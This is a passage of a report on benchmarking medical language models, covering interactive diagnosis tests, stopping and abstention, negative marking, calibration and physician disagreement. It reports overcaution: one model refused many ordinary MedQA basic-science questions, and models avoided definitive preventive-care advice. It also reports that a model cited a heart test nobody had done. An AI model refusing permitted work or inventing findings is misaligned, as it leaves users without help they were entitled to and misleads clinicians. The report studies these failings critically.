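In the emergency cases of Mehandru and colleagues, a physician had already chosen which blood results and scans the model would see. A working doctor has to ask for them. If nobody asks the woman with the suspected clot about operations or bleeding, the decision won't account for her new knee or her ulcer, and if nobody orders the CT scan, the doctor won't have its results. Interactive tests reproduce this situation by giving the model a few sentences about the patient and making it request everything else.

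Such evaluations can reveal two errors that a written question would not. A model may name a diagnosis before it has the evidence, or it may order tests that would not affect the patient's care.

### What a finished vignette gives away

The writer of a vignette already knows the answer, so the details they include can give it away. In the clot question, a test-taker can guess that the knee operation matters because the writer mentioned it. The normal X-ray shows that someone thought an X-ray was worth taking, and the lack of further results suggests that no more were needed. Even offering "seek more information" as a multiple-choice option, as many mARC-QA questions do, hints that something is missing.

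*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) gives some idea of how much later findings help a model diagnose a case. The researchers split 377 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s hospital cases into events, about eight per case. After the first event, OpenAI's o3 listed the right diagnosis among its possibilities in 27% of cases, and its accuracy rose with each event after that. In a separate test, models put the right diagnosis first about 2% to 3% less often when only the key normal findings were deleted. Most of the help seems to come from the abnormal results, which a doctor would have had to order.

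### The first interactive tests and what newer models do

Most early interactive tests for language models took existing cases and made the model ask for the details. MediQ (2024) hid most of a licensing-exam question and let the model ask a simulated patient for the missing information. AgentClinic (2024) also let the model order tests, and CRAFT-MD (2025) turned written vignettes into conversations. MIMIC-CDM (Hager et al., 2024) used 2,400 real hospital records of patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis or one of two other abdominal conditions, and provided examinations, blood results and scans on request. In all four, the models of the time did worse than when they received the whole case at once. On AgentClinic's version of MedQA, some models fell to less than a tenth of their original accuracy.

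Training has since removed most of the accuracy loss on MIMIC-CDM. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Without extra training, it was right 54.1% of the time from the patient's history alone and 76.9% with all the information. After the team trained one copy to choose tests and another to make the diagnosis, accuracy reached 93.4%, close to the 94.2% that a trained model reached with all the information. Better test selection explains only part of the gain, because a version that picked its tests at random still scored 84.8%. There were only three kinds of test to pick from and four possible diagnoses, so a bad choice lowered accuracy only a little.

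Conversation no longer lowers every model's score. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 333 clinician-written cases, each with a patient played by GPT-5.4-mini and a set of clinical tools. The tested model has 32 turns to question the patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. The team also gave models the patient's intake record all at once. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 12.9 points higher in the interactive version than from the record, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's was 34.5 points lower.

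The intake record contained the patient's history and medications but apparently no test results, so GPT-5.4's gain probably reflects the tests it could order more than any benefit from the interview. DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss is harder to explain. It is close to the best models on MedQA and asked about 87.8% of the topics that the clinicians thought essential, yet it named the right diagnosis in only 29.4% of these cases. It probably went wrong after the interview, since it completed all the required tool calls in only 13.8% of cases.

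### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark step by step

The best-known interactive test comes from Microsoft. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) converts 304 consecutive *New England Journal of Medicine* cases published between 2017 and 2025 into encounters that a model or a doctor can work through. The cases come from the same series of puzzle cases that Brodeur and colleagues and McDuff and colleagues used.

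Each case opens with two or three sentences. One describes a 63-year-old woman with shortness of breath, swelling, and soft-tissue thickening behind her abdomen and around her heart. At each turn, the model or doctor can ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A second model, the gatekeeper, answers the requests. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and has access to the whole published case, including the final diagnosis. Physicians wrote its rules, which require it to give only what a doctor could learn from that question or test, refuse vague requests, and never interpret a result. For example, an agent has to order a blood count by name, because "blood work" is too vague.

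Agents often request information that the published case doesn't include. In early trials the gatekeeper answered "Not Available", and the team noticed that agents could infer from this that the real doctors had investigated something else. The gatekeeper now generates a made-up result that fits the rest of the case, and the agent can't tell which results are real.

A third model, the judge, compares the agent's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The judge runs on o3. Physicians who regraded 112 diagnoses disagreed with it on five.

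Costs accumulate throughout, which discourages an agent from ordering every available scan. Each unbroken series of questions counts as one $300 doctor's visit, and a language model prices each test by matching it to a large US health system's 2023 price list.

The team ran its own system on the 63-year-old woman's case on the day the journal published it. After three rounds of five questions, the system identified IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that thickens tissue, as a possible diagnosis and ordered a cheap blood test for it along with some routine ones. When the IgG4 level came back normal, the system moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare build-up of certain white blood cells, to the top of its list and ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays, which both fitted that disease.

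This system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses, one picks the tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work. They debate before each step. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other things, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

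| Who or what diagnosed | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

### How fair the comparison with doctors is

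Microsoft's main claim is that its system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. Of the 21 physicians, 17 were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They spent about 12 minutes on each case. The team barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the published cases are easy to find online. This was reasonable, but it means the physicians' score of 19.9% came from generalists working from memory on problems they would normally look up or refer to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

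The doctors attempted only the newest 56 cases, while the models' headline scores cover all 304. This difference doesn't favor the models, which tended to do better on the 56. Most of those 56 cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization can't explain the models' lead over the doctors.

Even the best of the 21 doctors scored only 41%, probably more because the cases are hard for generalists than because the doctors had to gather information. When McDuff and colleagues gave internists cases from the same series already written up, only about a third of the internists' lists of possible diagnoses contained the right one. The benchmark therefore mixes two abilities, knowing rare diseases and investigating a patient well.

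Every patient in the set also has a condition notable enough to publish. None are healthy or have a minor illness that will pass, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. When a disease is rare, most positive tests for it are usually false alarms, as with the positive scan in the healthy 25-year-old. An agent that always suspects a rare disease would do well on these cases but would order many unnecessary biopsies in a general practice.

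The invented results are the most doubtful part of the design, because the gatekeeper writes them with access to the final diagnosis. In the 63-year-old woman's case, the normal IgG4 level, the biopsy and the leg X-rays were all invented. The system had listed the cells that would prove Erdheim-Chester disease, and the invented biopsy contained exactly those cells. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue or come back inconclusive. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight, and decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. But they were looking for hints and for results that nobody had ordered, so their review doesn't rule out invented tests that are more reliable than any real one. The doctors being tested used the same gatekeeper, but an agent that orders more tests gains more from tests that never mislead.

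On a budget, MAI-DxO cost less than a third as much as plain o3 and solved about four more of the 304 cases, which is no real difference. Only the combined panels were significantly more accurate than o3. The saving depends on how much the plain model overspends. When *GraphDx* (2026), which introduces a competing system, ran MAI-DxO with DeepSeek-V3 on MedQA cases, accuracy improved, but the tests cost $2,460 a case, compared with $1,062 for DeepSeek-V3 alone.

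Dollars are also a poor measure of the burden a test puts on a patient. For the woman with the suspected clot, the problem with the CT scan was the three-hour wait. The benchmark's running total leaves out waiting, pain and the risks of a procedure.

### Real chest-pain visits

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles missing results in the opposite way. Its benchmark, EDBench-CP, replays 9,302 real chest pain visits to a Boston emergency department. If the model orders a test that the hospital never did, the environment reports that no result is available and still charges for the test. This avoids inventing results, but it reveals which tests the treating doctors didn't order, and a model that takes a different, sensible route gets no credit for it.

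The model starts with the triage record and the patient's history. The only written histories came from discharge summaries, which often mention the diagnosis. The team therefore had a language model rewrite each history as it would have read on arrival, and checked that the result didn't reveal the diagnosis. An ECG costs $15, a blood draw $45 and a CT scan of the lung arteries $281. After at most 20 steps, the model must write its diagnosis in its own words, and a model judge compares it with the discharge diagnosis.

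One of the visits resembles the report's running example. A 55-year-old man came in with a heart rate of 124 and three weeks of chest pain and breathlessness. Qwen3.8-27B ordered an ECG, which showed no sign of a major heart attack, and then a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Troponin was normal, but the same blood sample showed a high D-dimer, which can be a sign of clotting. The model ordered the CT scan, found clots in both lungs, and stopped after four steps, having spent $341.

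The team graded ten open-weight models on 400 visits. In 139 visits, the main diagnosis was time-critical, a condition such as a heart attack, lung clot or torn aorta that can kill within hours. The table shows some of the models. A dangerous miss is a time-critical case in which the model's answer scored 1 or 2 out of 5.

| Model | Average score (1 to 5) | Dangerous misses | Median cost | Requests that returned nothing |
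|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | 30.2% | $105 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.25 | 24.5% | $374 | 20.9% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 3.08 | 25.9% | $420 | 60.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 3.03 | 34.5% | $332 | 39.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | 35.3% | $341 | 27.3% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.73 | 45.3% | $326 | 33.2% |

Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score and was right about half the time. All ten models missed roughly a quarter or more of the time-critical conditions. The miss rate is the more reliable of the two results. Across grades from a physician and two versions of the judge, the share of correct answers varied by up to 12.5 points and the miss rate by only 2.2.

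Wu and colleagues also separated choosing tests from interpreting them. Each model diagnosed the same patients from the arrival information alone, and again with the whole record in front of it. The share of the possible improvement that a model achieves by ordering its own tests is

(score with its own tests − score on arrival) / (score with everything − score on arrival)

Qwen3.8-27B achieved 74% of it and Gemma-4-31B only 27%, although Gemma did about as well as the best models when it had the full record. The two would score similarly on a test that supplies all the findings.

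Stopping too early was a clear problem in the missed heart attacks. Troponin can take hours to rise, so doctors repeat the test, but in these cases the models typically looked at one troponin result when three were available. One patient on dialysis had a troponin level 39 times the upper limit. Qwen3.8-27B attributed this to long-standing kidney disease and noted that a rising level would settle the question, but never repeated the test. It later cited a normal result from another heart test that nobody had done, and diagnosed chest pain unrelated to the heart. When given the whole record, the same model recognized the heart attack.

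Other models ordered too many tests. Hulu-Med-30A3 spent 84% of its money on tests with no result, often by reordering the same missing scan until it ran out of steps. Some of this waste comes from the replay, because a real hospital would have done the scan. The repeated orders are a failure of the model, since the environment had already reported that the scan had no result.

Better test ordering would not have fixed every failure. In 45% of the failed cases, the same model also failed with the full record, often because it gave one striking result more weight than the patient's history. The models did best on lung clots, getting 74.8% of cases right. They ordered the CT scan in 77% of those cases, and were right 84% of the time when they ordered it and 44% when they did not. Part of that gap must come from models ordering the scan when they already suspected a clot.

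Four emergency physicians in Hangzhou worked through the same visits. After the team removed careless attempts, such as those finished in under 30 seconds, 307 remained. On those, the physicians were right 36.8% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B was right 57.0% of the time. The physicians missed 42 of 125 time-critical conditions, and the model missed 31. These figures don't show how well a good emergency doctor would do, because the physicians read machine-translated American records and their miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%. On one physician's patients, the model missed 10 of 23 time-critical conditions and the physician missed 6.

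The results also leave out the strongest models, because the team tested only open-weight models it could run on its own machines. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital, but for many of them doctors ruled out the dangerous causes and found no other cause. The set is therefore a better test of over-diagnosis than Microsoft's puzzle cases.

### Knowing when there is enough

Neither benchmark has a standard for the right moment to stop. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) provides one for psychiatry, where a scan is unlikely to settle the diagnosis. Its benchmark, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 anonymized notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, translated into English and divided into up to five sections, in this order: symptoms on arrival, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, the psychologist's tests and any relevant physical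 illnesses.

One note opens with a woman who arrives agitated and aggressive, seems to be hallucinating, and believes that people want to harm her. Several disorders could cause these symptoms. The next section adds that she has a psychiatric history and that the symptoms began after she stopped treatment.

Two psychiatrists read each complete note and marked the earliest section at which they could have made a diagnosis, or recorded that the whole note was not enough. They agreed on whether the note was enough in 90.4% of cases, and a third psychiatrist settled the rest. When both thought it was enough, they chose the same section 94.1% of the time.

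The model reads the sections in order and can diagnose, ask for more information or abstain. Diagnosing ends the case, and asking for more information reveals the next section. A diagnosis made before the model sees the psychiatrists' section counts as premature.

When the prompt simply asked for a diagnosis, most of the models' diagnoses were premature, and the premature ones were less accurate than those made on time. At the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in only about a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists would have, Claude Opus 4.6 in more than half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than one in ten. This is partly because the prompt told the models to provide a diagnosis. When the prompt invited them to ask or abstain, premature diagnoses fell sharply, but the models then failed to diagnose many patients at all.

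The same trade-off appeared when models read the complete note and had permission to abstain:

| Model | Diagnosed when the note was insufficient | Abstained when the note was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Med42-v2-8B (medical) | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69.0% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 24.0% | 58.3% |

Only about 9% of the notes had too little information for a diagnosis. A program that always gave a diagnosis would therefore correctly choose whether to diagnose or abstain about 91% of the time, more often than any of these four models. A single accuracy figure would reward this reckless behaviour, which is a good reason to report unwarranted diagnoses and unnecessary abstentions separately.

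Safe-Psych measures little besides when a model stops. Any specific question reveals the next section of the note, so a poor question gets the model as much information as a good one. Presacan and colleagues also point out that the psychiatrists had seen the whole note before marking the earliest sufficient section, which may have led them to mark it too early. If so, the true rate of premature diagnosis is higher than reported.

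Waiting for more evidence doesn't always help. In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to diagnose abdominal pain from hospital records and tested it on 367 patients. It was wrong 28.3% of the time from the history alone and 34.3% of the time after all the tests. When it chose when to stop, it ordered an average of 1.5 tests and was wrong 30.8% of the time. The rise in errors with more tests resembles the falling accuracy in Mehandru and colleagues' cases.

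Wu and Rus then added a separate program that estimates how likely the current diagnosis is to be wrong. It can accept the diagnosis, let the model order its next test, or pass the patient to a doctor. They measure the system's error rate among the patients it diagnoses, the share of patients it diagnoses, and the cost. With the program, the system diagnosed 78.8% of the patients and was wrong about 16.9% of those. Per 100 patients, that is about 13 wrong diagnoses and 65 right ones, compared with 31 wrong and 69 right without the program. The system also ordered fewer than half as many tests. The researchers had already seen the answers for these patients while developing the method, and they describe the result as exploratory.

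### The right diagnosis after an incomplete workup

A model can also stop gathering information too early and still reach the right diagnosis. The clinicians who wrote the KlinikeBench cases listed the topics the model must ask about and the tools it must use, typically four topics and five tools per case. To pass, a model has to cover all of them, respect any limits on its actions and name the right diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly and passed 29.4%, the highest pass rate of the 31 models. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed 87.4% correctly and passed 24.3%.

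All-or-nothing marking makes this gap look larger than it is, as it did in Rao and colleagues' study. Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the essential topics on average and used every required tool in 44.1% of the cases. With five tools per case, it would reach 44.1% by using each one about 85% of the time. Another clinician might also reasonably have skipped one of the five. But some models do guess from very little information. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% of the cases correctly and used all the required tools in only 8.7%.

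Removing the step limit didn't help much. On a sample of 50 cases, Claude Opus 5 passed 34% with the usual 32 steps and 38% with no limit, a difference of two cases. Fang and colleagues kept the limit of ten turns with the patient in both versions, so even with unlimited steps for ordering tests, the model may have run out of turns to question the patient.

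## Scoring confidence, abstention and disagreement between experts

A test that counts only right diagnoses rewards guessing, even by a test-taker with no idea, because a blank and a wrong answer both score zero. A doctor who isn't sure can order a scan, phone a colleague or tell the patient that the cause isn't clear yet, and any of these can be better than a confident mistake.

### Taking points off for wrong answers

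Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores 0. Abstaining means declining to answer, or saying that the information doesn't settle the question. If a test-taker's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

which is above 0 only if

p > k / (1 + k)

Plain accuracy sets k at 0, so the cut-off is 0% and guessing never lowers the score. With k = 1 the cut-off is 50%, and with k = 4 it is 80%. The treatment threshold has the same formula, with k as the harm of acting wrongly and 1 as the benefit of acting rightly.

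The penalty can reverse a ranking. Imagine that model A answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right, while model B abstains on 25, gets 72 right and gets 3 wrong:

| Penalty k | Answer only above | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 | 72 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 69 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 60 |

Model B gains because it abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. A model that abstains on questions it would have got right loses those points. In Okonkwo and colleagues' MedQA results, Claude Fable 5 gave 15 fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 but, because of its refusals, about 207 fewer right ones. GPT-5 stays ahead until k, the penalty for a wrong answer, reaches about 14. At that penalty, a test-taker should answer only when more than 93% sure. The refusals were mostly on basic science questions and probably had more to do with the topic than with doubt about the answer.

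Nobody can derive k, the penalty for a wrong answer, from the data, because it expresses how bad a mistake is. A wrong answer about an anticoagulant can kill, while one about an enzyme does little harm, so a single k for a whole exam is a compromise. Scoring an abstention as zero also assumes that somebody else can take over. If a model answers "I don't know" about the woman with the suspected clot and nobody else decides, she doesn't get the first dose before the scan. Finally, the examiner has to state the penalty in the instructions, because a model told only to answer is given no reason to abstain.

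### Calibration and the Brier score

Negative marking shows a model's confidence only through whether it answered. A percentage could be more useful to a doctor if the model is calibrated. A calibrated model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are correct. Researchers check calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were correct.

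The Brier score measures errors in confidence. It is the average, across questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability that the answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Take a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 95%. Its score is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625. If it stated 60% instead, it would score 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. In general, a model that is right with probability p and states c has an expected score of

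p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second term is the penalty for misstating confidence. It is zero only when c equals p, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. Here it is 0.35² = 0.1225, the difference between the two scores. The overconfident model does worse than one that states 50% confidence in every answer, which always scores 0.25.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping a doctor find its mistakes. If it answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60% confidence, it is calibrated, but the doctor can't tell which answers to check. Another model might also be right 60% of the time overall, but state 90% confidence on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and be right at those rates. The doctor then knows which half to check, and the model's Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the first model (lower is better).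 A common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate them.

### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. Researchers can also read the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word as it writes, or ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer.

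Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, compared these methods on MedQA. Their main system collects eight answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model. If the answers differ, it looks up medical texts and tries again, for up to eight rounds. The AUROCs show how well each kind of confidence separated right final answers from wrong ones:

| Source of the confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Percentage that the model states | 0.585 |
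| Probability that the model gives to its own answer being true | 0.602 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.400 |
| Agreement among the first eight answers | 0.677 |

Counting agreement did best, though its score of 0.677 isn't high. The average word probability was misleading here because it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

Stated confidence did even worse in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025). The study took 655 questions from specialist licensing exams and had GPT-4 reword each one twice, for a total of 1,965. Twelve models of the GPT-4o generation answered each question and divided 100% confidence among the four options. Their stated confidence averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The largest gap for a single model in the results table is 5.9 points, for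 Llama-3-70B, though the abstract gives 5.4, for GPT-4o.

The weaker models were more overconfident. Qwen2-7B got 46% right with an average confidence of 75.5%, and it was more confident when it was wrong. GPT-4o was underconfident, with 73.8% right and an average confidence of 63%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence of 69.7% was close to its accuracy of 74%, but it averaged 70.5% on right answers and 67.4% on wrong ones, a difference too small to help identify its mistakes. The models had to reply in a fixed data format, which probably kept them from working through the question before stating their confidence.

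Kim and colleagues measured models' confidence on mARC-QA, their set of 100 trap questions, by how often a model's answers agreed across repeated runs. They ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days each time to vary the text slightly. The best models' answers, including those of o1 and DeepSeek-R1, agreed far more often than they were correct. Smaller models were even more overconfident. Accuracy and Brier scores were both much worse on mARC-QA than on 254 ordinary clinical questions.

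Part of this overconfidence may come from the method. Where possible, the team set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero, so that a model picks the most likely word each time. A model that favours one answer by 55% to 45% may then give that answer in nearly all 15 runs and appear almost certain. The questions were also designed to lure every run towards the same wrong answer. The result shows that a model can be consistently wrong on misleading questions, but it doesn't estimate overconfidence on ordinary patients.

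### Unanimous and wrong

A model can repeat a mistake even when a question contains no trap. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the first eight answers were identical on 746 of the MedQA questions (59%), and wrong on 100 of those. On MedXpertQA, the specialist-level set, the eight answers were identical on 29% of questions and wrong on 79% of those. Counting agreement can't flag any of these errors, because the count is eight out of eight whether the answer is right or wrong.

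These are small models, with about 8 billion parameters. The best current models get about 95% of MedQA right, so they can't be unanimously wrong on more than about 5% of it. On MedXpertQA, where the best models still miss a third or more of the questions, unanimous errors could be much more common.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to tell whether a model's eight unanimous answers are right or wrong. The first compares the explanations given with the answers, on the theory that they vary more when the model is repeating an error than when it knows the answer. This method reached an AUROC of 0.587. The second searches for evidence against the model's answer, shows it to the model, and collects eight new answers. Across three sets of questions, the majority changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

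The difference is clear, but a changed majority is a weak sign that an answer is wrong. At those rates, with 100 wrong answers and 646 right ones, the challenge would change 14 to 27 of the wrong answers and 21 to 36 of the right ones, leaving at least 73 wrong answers in place.

The team then combined the two scores and used questions with known answers to choose a cut-off that should keep the error rate on similar questions below 15%. The system answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, compared with 13.4% when it answered all of them. At these rates, applying the cut-off to all 746 questions would lose about 271 right answers and avoid about 63 wrong ones. Under the scoring rule above, this improves the score only if k is more than about 4.3.

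### Models that return probabilities

Decision models, a newer kind of system, take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a choice with a probability for each option, without writing any text. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models and 15 configurations of ordinary language models on MedQA in October 2026. The decision models answered between 67.7% and 89.1% of questions correctly, and the ordinary models between 78.3% and 96.9%.

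The same stated probability turned out to mean different things in different models. The table shows how often some of them were wrong when they gave their answer a probability of at least 90%:

| Decision model | Answers at 90% or more | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 877 | 15 (1.7%) |
| Luna Decisions | 979 | 26 (2.7%) |
| Kev 4B | 199 | 6 (3.0%) |
| Solar Decide | 1,017 | 110 (10.8%) |
| Solar Decide Flash | 752 | 96 (12.8%) |

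In this confidence band, JEV and Solar Decide both gave their answers an average probability of about 98%. JEV was right 98.3% of the time and Solar Decide 89.2%, so only JEV was calibrated of the two. Kev 4B had the lowest accuracy of all 13 models, but it was seldom wrong on the few answers it gave with high confidence.

Luna Decisions had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.071. If it had given 89%, its overall accuracy, as its confidence on every question, it would have scored about 0.097, so its probabilities help identify which answers are wrong.

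A model with good probabilities can raise its score by abstaining. With k = 4, JEV would score 528 points if it answered every question and 802 if it abstained whenever its probability was below 90%. But GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate ordinary model in the study, would score 1,073 without abstaining. Its accuracy is eight or nine percentage points higher than JEV's, which adds more to its score than abstaining adds to JEV's, at least on exam questions that may have been in every model's training data.

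JEV gave its chosen answer exactly the same probability in all three runs on only 45% of the questions. The average change between runs was about 1.5 percentage points, but Freyer and colleagues point out that a hospital with a 90% cut-off might accept an answer at 91% one day and send it to a doctor at 89% the next. Four of the other models returned identical probabilities every time.

### Questions that nobody could answer

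*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot et al., 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, which, unlike the question sets discussed so far, includes questions with no right answer among the listed diagnoses or treatments. It adds the options "I don't know or cannot answer" and "None of the above" to MedQA questions. Some new questions concern an organ that doesn't exist, so medical knowledge can't help, and others leave out the right answer. The twelve models tested consistently failed to recognize the limits of their knowledge and gave confident answers even when no listed diagnosis or treatment was correct.

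The questions about an invented organ are a clean test, but only of whether a model admits that it has never heard of something. The missing-answer questions are open to the same objections as Bedi and colleagues' altered questions. Neither the invented-organ questions nor the missing-answer questions resemble the usual difficulty in a clinic, where the condition is real but the patient's history is incomplete.

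Models can also withhold an answer when they should give one, and a test that rewards only caution would not detect this. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared models' advice with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which reviews the evidence for screening and other preventive care. When the two differed, it was mainly because the models avoided definitive statements. Newer models agreed with the Task Force much more often.

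The same problem affects attempts to train or prompt models to be humbler. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework from researchers at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that makes models seek context and hedge. With BODHI, one model asked an appropriate clarifying question in 97% of cases, up from under 8%, and another did so in about 74%, up from zero. Judging the improvement also requires knowing how often the models asked when no information was missing. In Presacan and colleagues' psychiatric cases, prompts that invited models to abstain stopped premature diagnosis but left many patients undiagnosed.

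### Missing information and disagreement between experts

"I don't know" can be the right answer for two reasons. If nobody has asked the woman about bleeding, the doctor lacks a fact that would change the decision, and the remedy is to ask. Once the ulcer is on record, two experienced doctors can still disagree. Suppose both put the chance of a clot at 20%. One accepts the earlier threshold of 40% and waits for the scan. The other thinks a single dose adds little risk of bleeding and puts the harm at 2 instead of 6. With the benefit still at 9, the threshold falls to 2/11, or about 18%, so this doctor treats. Asking the patient more questions won't resolve this disagreement, so a model would do better to say that doctors differ here and that the decision depends on how dangerous one dose is after a recent ulcer.

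An Israeli study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggests that models have most trouble where doctors disagree. The Hebrew article *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports that the researchers turned 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against low-value care, into 225 scenarios. Some describe a patient who needs no test or treatment, and parallel versions add details that justify one. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that six models did not recommend unnecessary care in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in only 0.6%. But they recommended unnecessary electrocardiograms for low-risk patients in 28.3% of responses, and unnecessary thyroid ultrasounds for small nodules found by chance in 42.8%.

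The researchers suggest that the models learned the medical profession's doubts, along with its knowledge, from medical literature. That is plausible, but testing it would require giving the same scenarios to doctors to see whether they split on the same topics, and Swan gives no such figures. If doctors are divided about these nodules, it is also strange to call 42.8% an error rate, because it measures how often the models' recommendations went against the campaign. On identical cases, the rate of unnecessary recommendations ranged from below 10% for some chatbots to 80% for others, so the average may hide models that each answer consistently.

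### AcuityBench

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) directly measures disagreement between doctors. It contains 914 patient messages, forum posts, chatbot conversations and vignettes from five public datasets. The task is to say how soon each person needs care: A, stay at home and watch; B, see a doctor within weeks; C, within 24 to 48 hours; or D, go to the emergency department now. Where the original label didn't fit this scale, five emergency physicians from a group of 20 rated the case without seeing each other's answers, and could choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible.

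The physicians largely agreed on most cases, but they disagreed enough on 217 that the team put those in a separate ambiguous set. Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. A physician reading a forum post can't ask follow-up questions, and two physicians may fill the same gap with different guesses. Adding the missing facts and checking whether the physicians then agreed would separate these cases from those where they disagree for other reasons.

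The team ran 12 models five times on each ambiguous case and compared the spread of their answers with the physicians'. No model closely matched the physicians' spread, and the models' answers generally varied less. Some mismatch is unavoidable. If half of all doctors would choose C and half D, two panels of five doctors would split exactly the same way only about a quarter of the time.

A deeper problem with comparing the two spreads is that five runs of one model are more like one doctor answering five times than like five doctors. A doctor who always answers C may still know that many colleagues would say D. A better way to test whether a model can predict this disagreement would be to ask it what share of emergency physicians would choose each level.

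In a different task, GPT-5.4 was given all the physicians' ratings for a case and asked to explain the source of the disagreement and then choose a level. A physician reviewed its replies on 20 of the most disputed cases. The reviewer agreed with the model's level in 10 cases and with the panel's median rating in only 6. Random choices among the four levels would match the reviewer in about 5. But the reviewer rated the model's account of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in all 20 cases, and 5 out of 5 in 15. So the model and the reviewer seem to have identified the same difficulty even when they chose different levels. However, only one physician judged the accounts, and the model might not identify the difficulty in a message without the five physicians' ratings.

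### Three ways to score a disputed case

Suppose three of five physicians choose C for a message about chest pain and two choose D. A grader could compare the model's answer with the majority's label, compare the model's answers with the whole distribution of the panel's answers, or score the model's explanation with a rubric (a list of criteria). One way to compare the distributions is to calculate the average number of levels the model's answers would have to move to match the panel's, where 0 is a perfect match.

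| Model's replies over five runs | Majority label | Distance from the panel | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| C every time, no explanation | Right | 0.4 | Fails |
| D every time, explains why doctors differ | Wrong | 0.6 | Passes |
| C three times and D twice, no explanation | Right on most runs | 0 | Fails |

The majority label is easy to produce and understand, but it treats three votes out of five as the truth, so the right answer could change if one physician changed their mind. On cases as disputed as the 20 in the review, a model's score against a single label is mostly noise.

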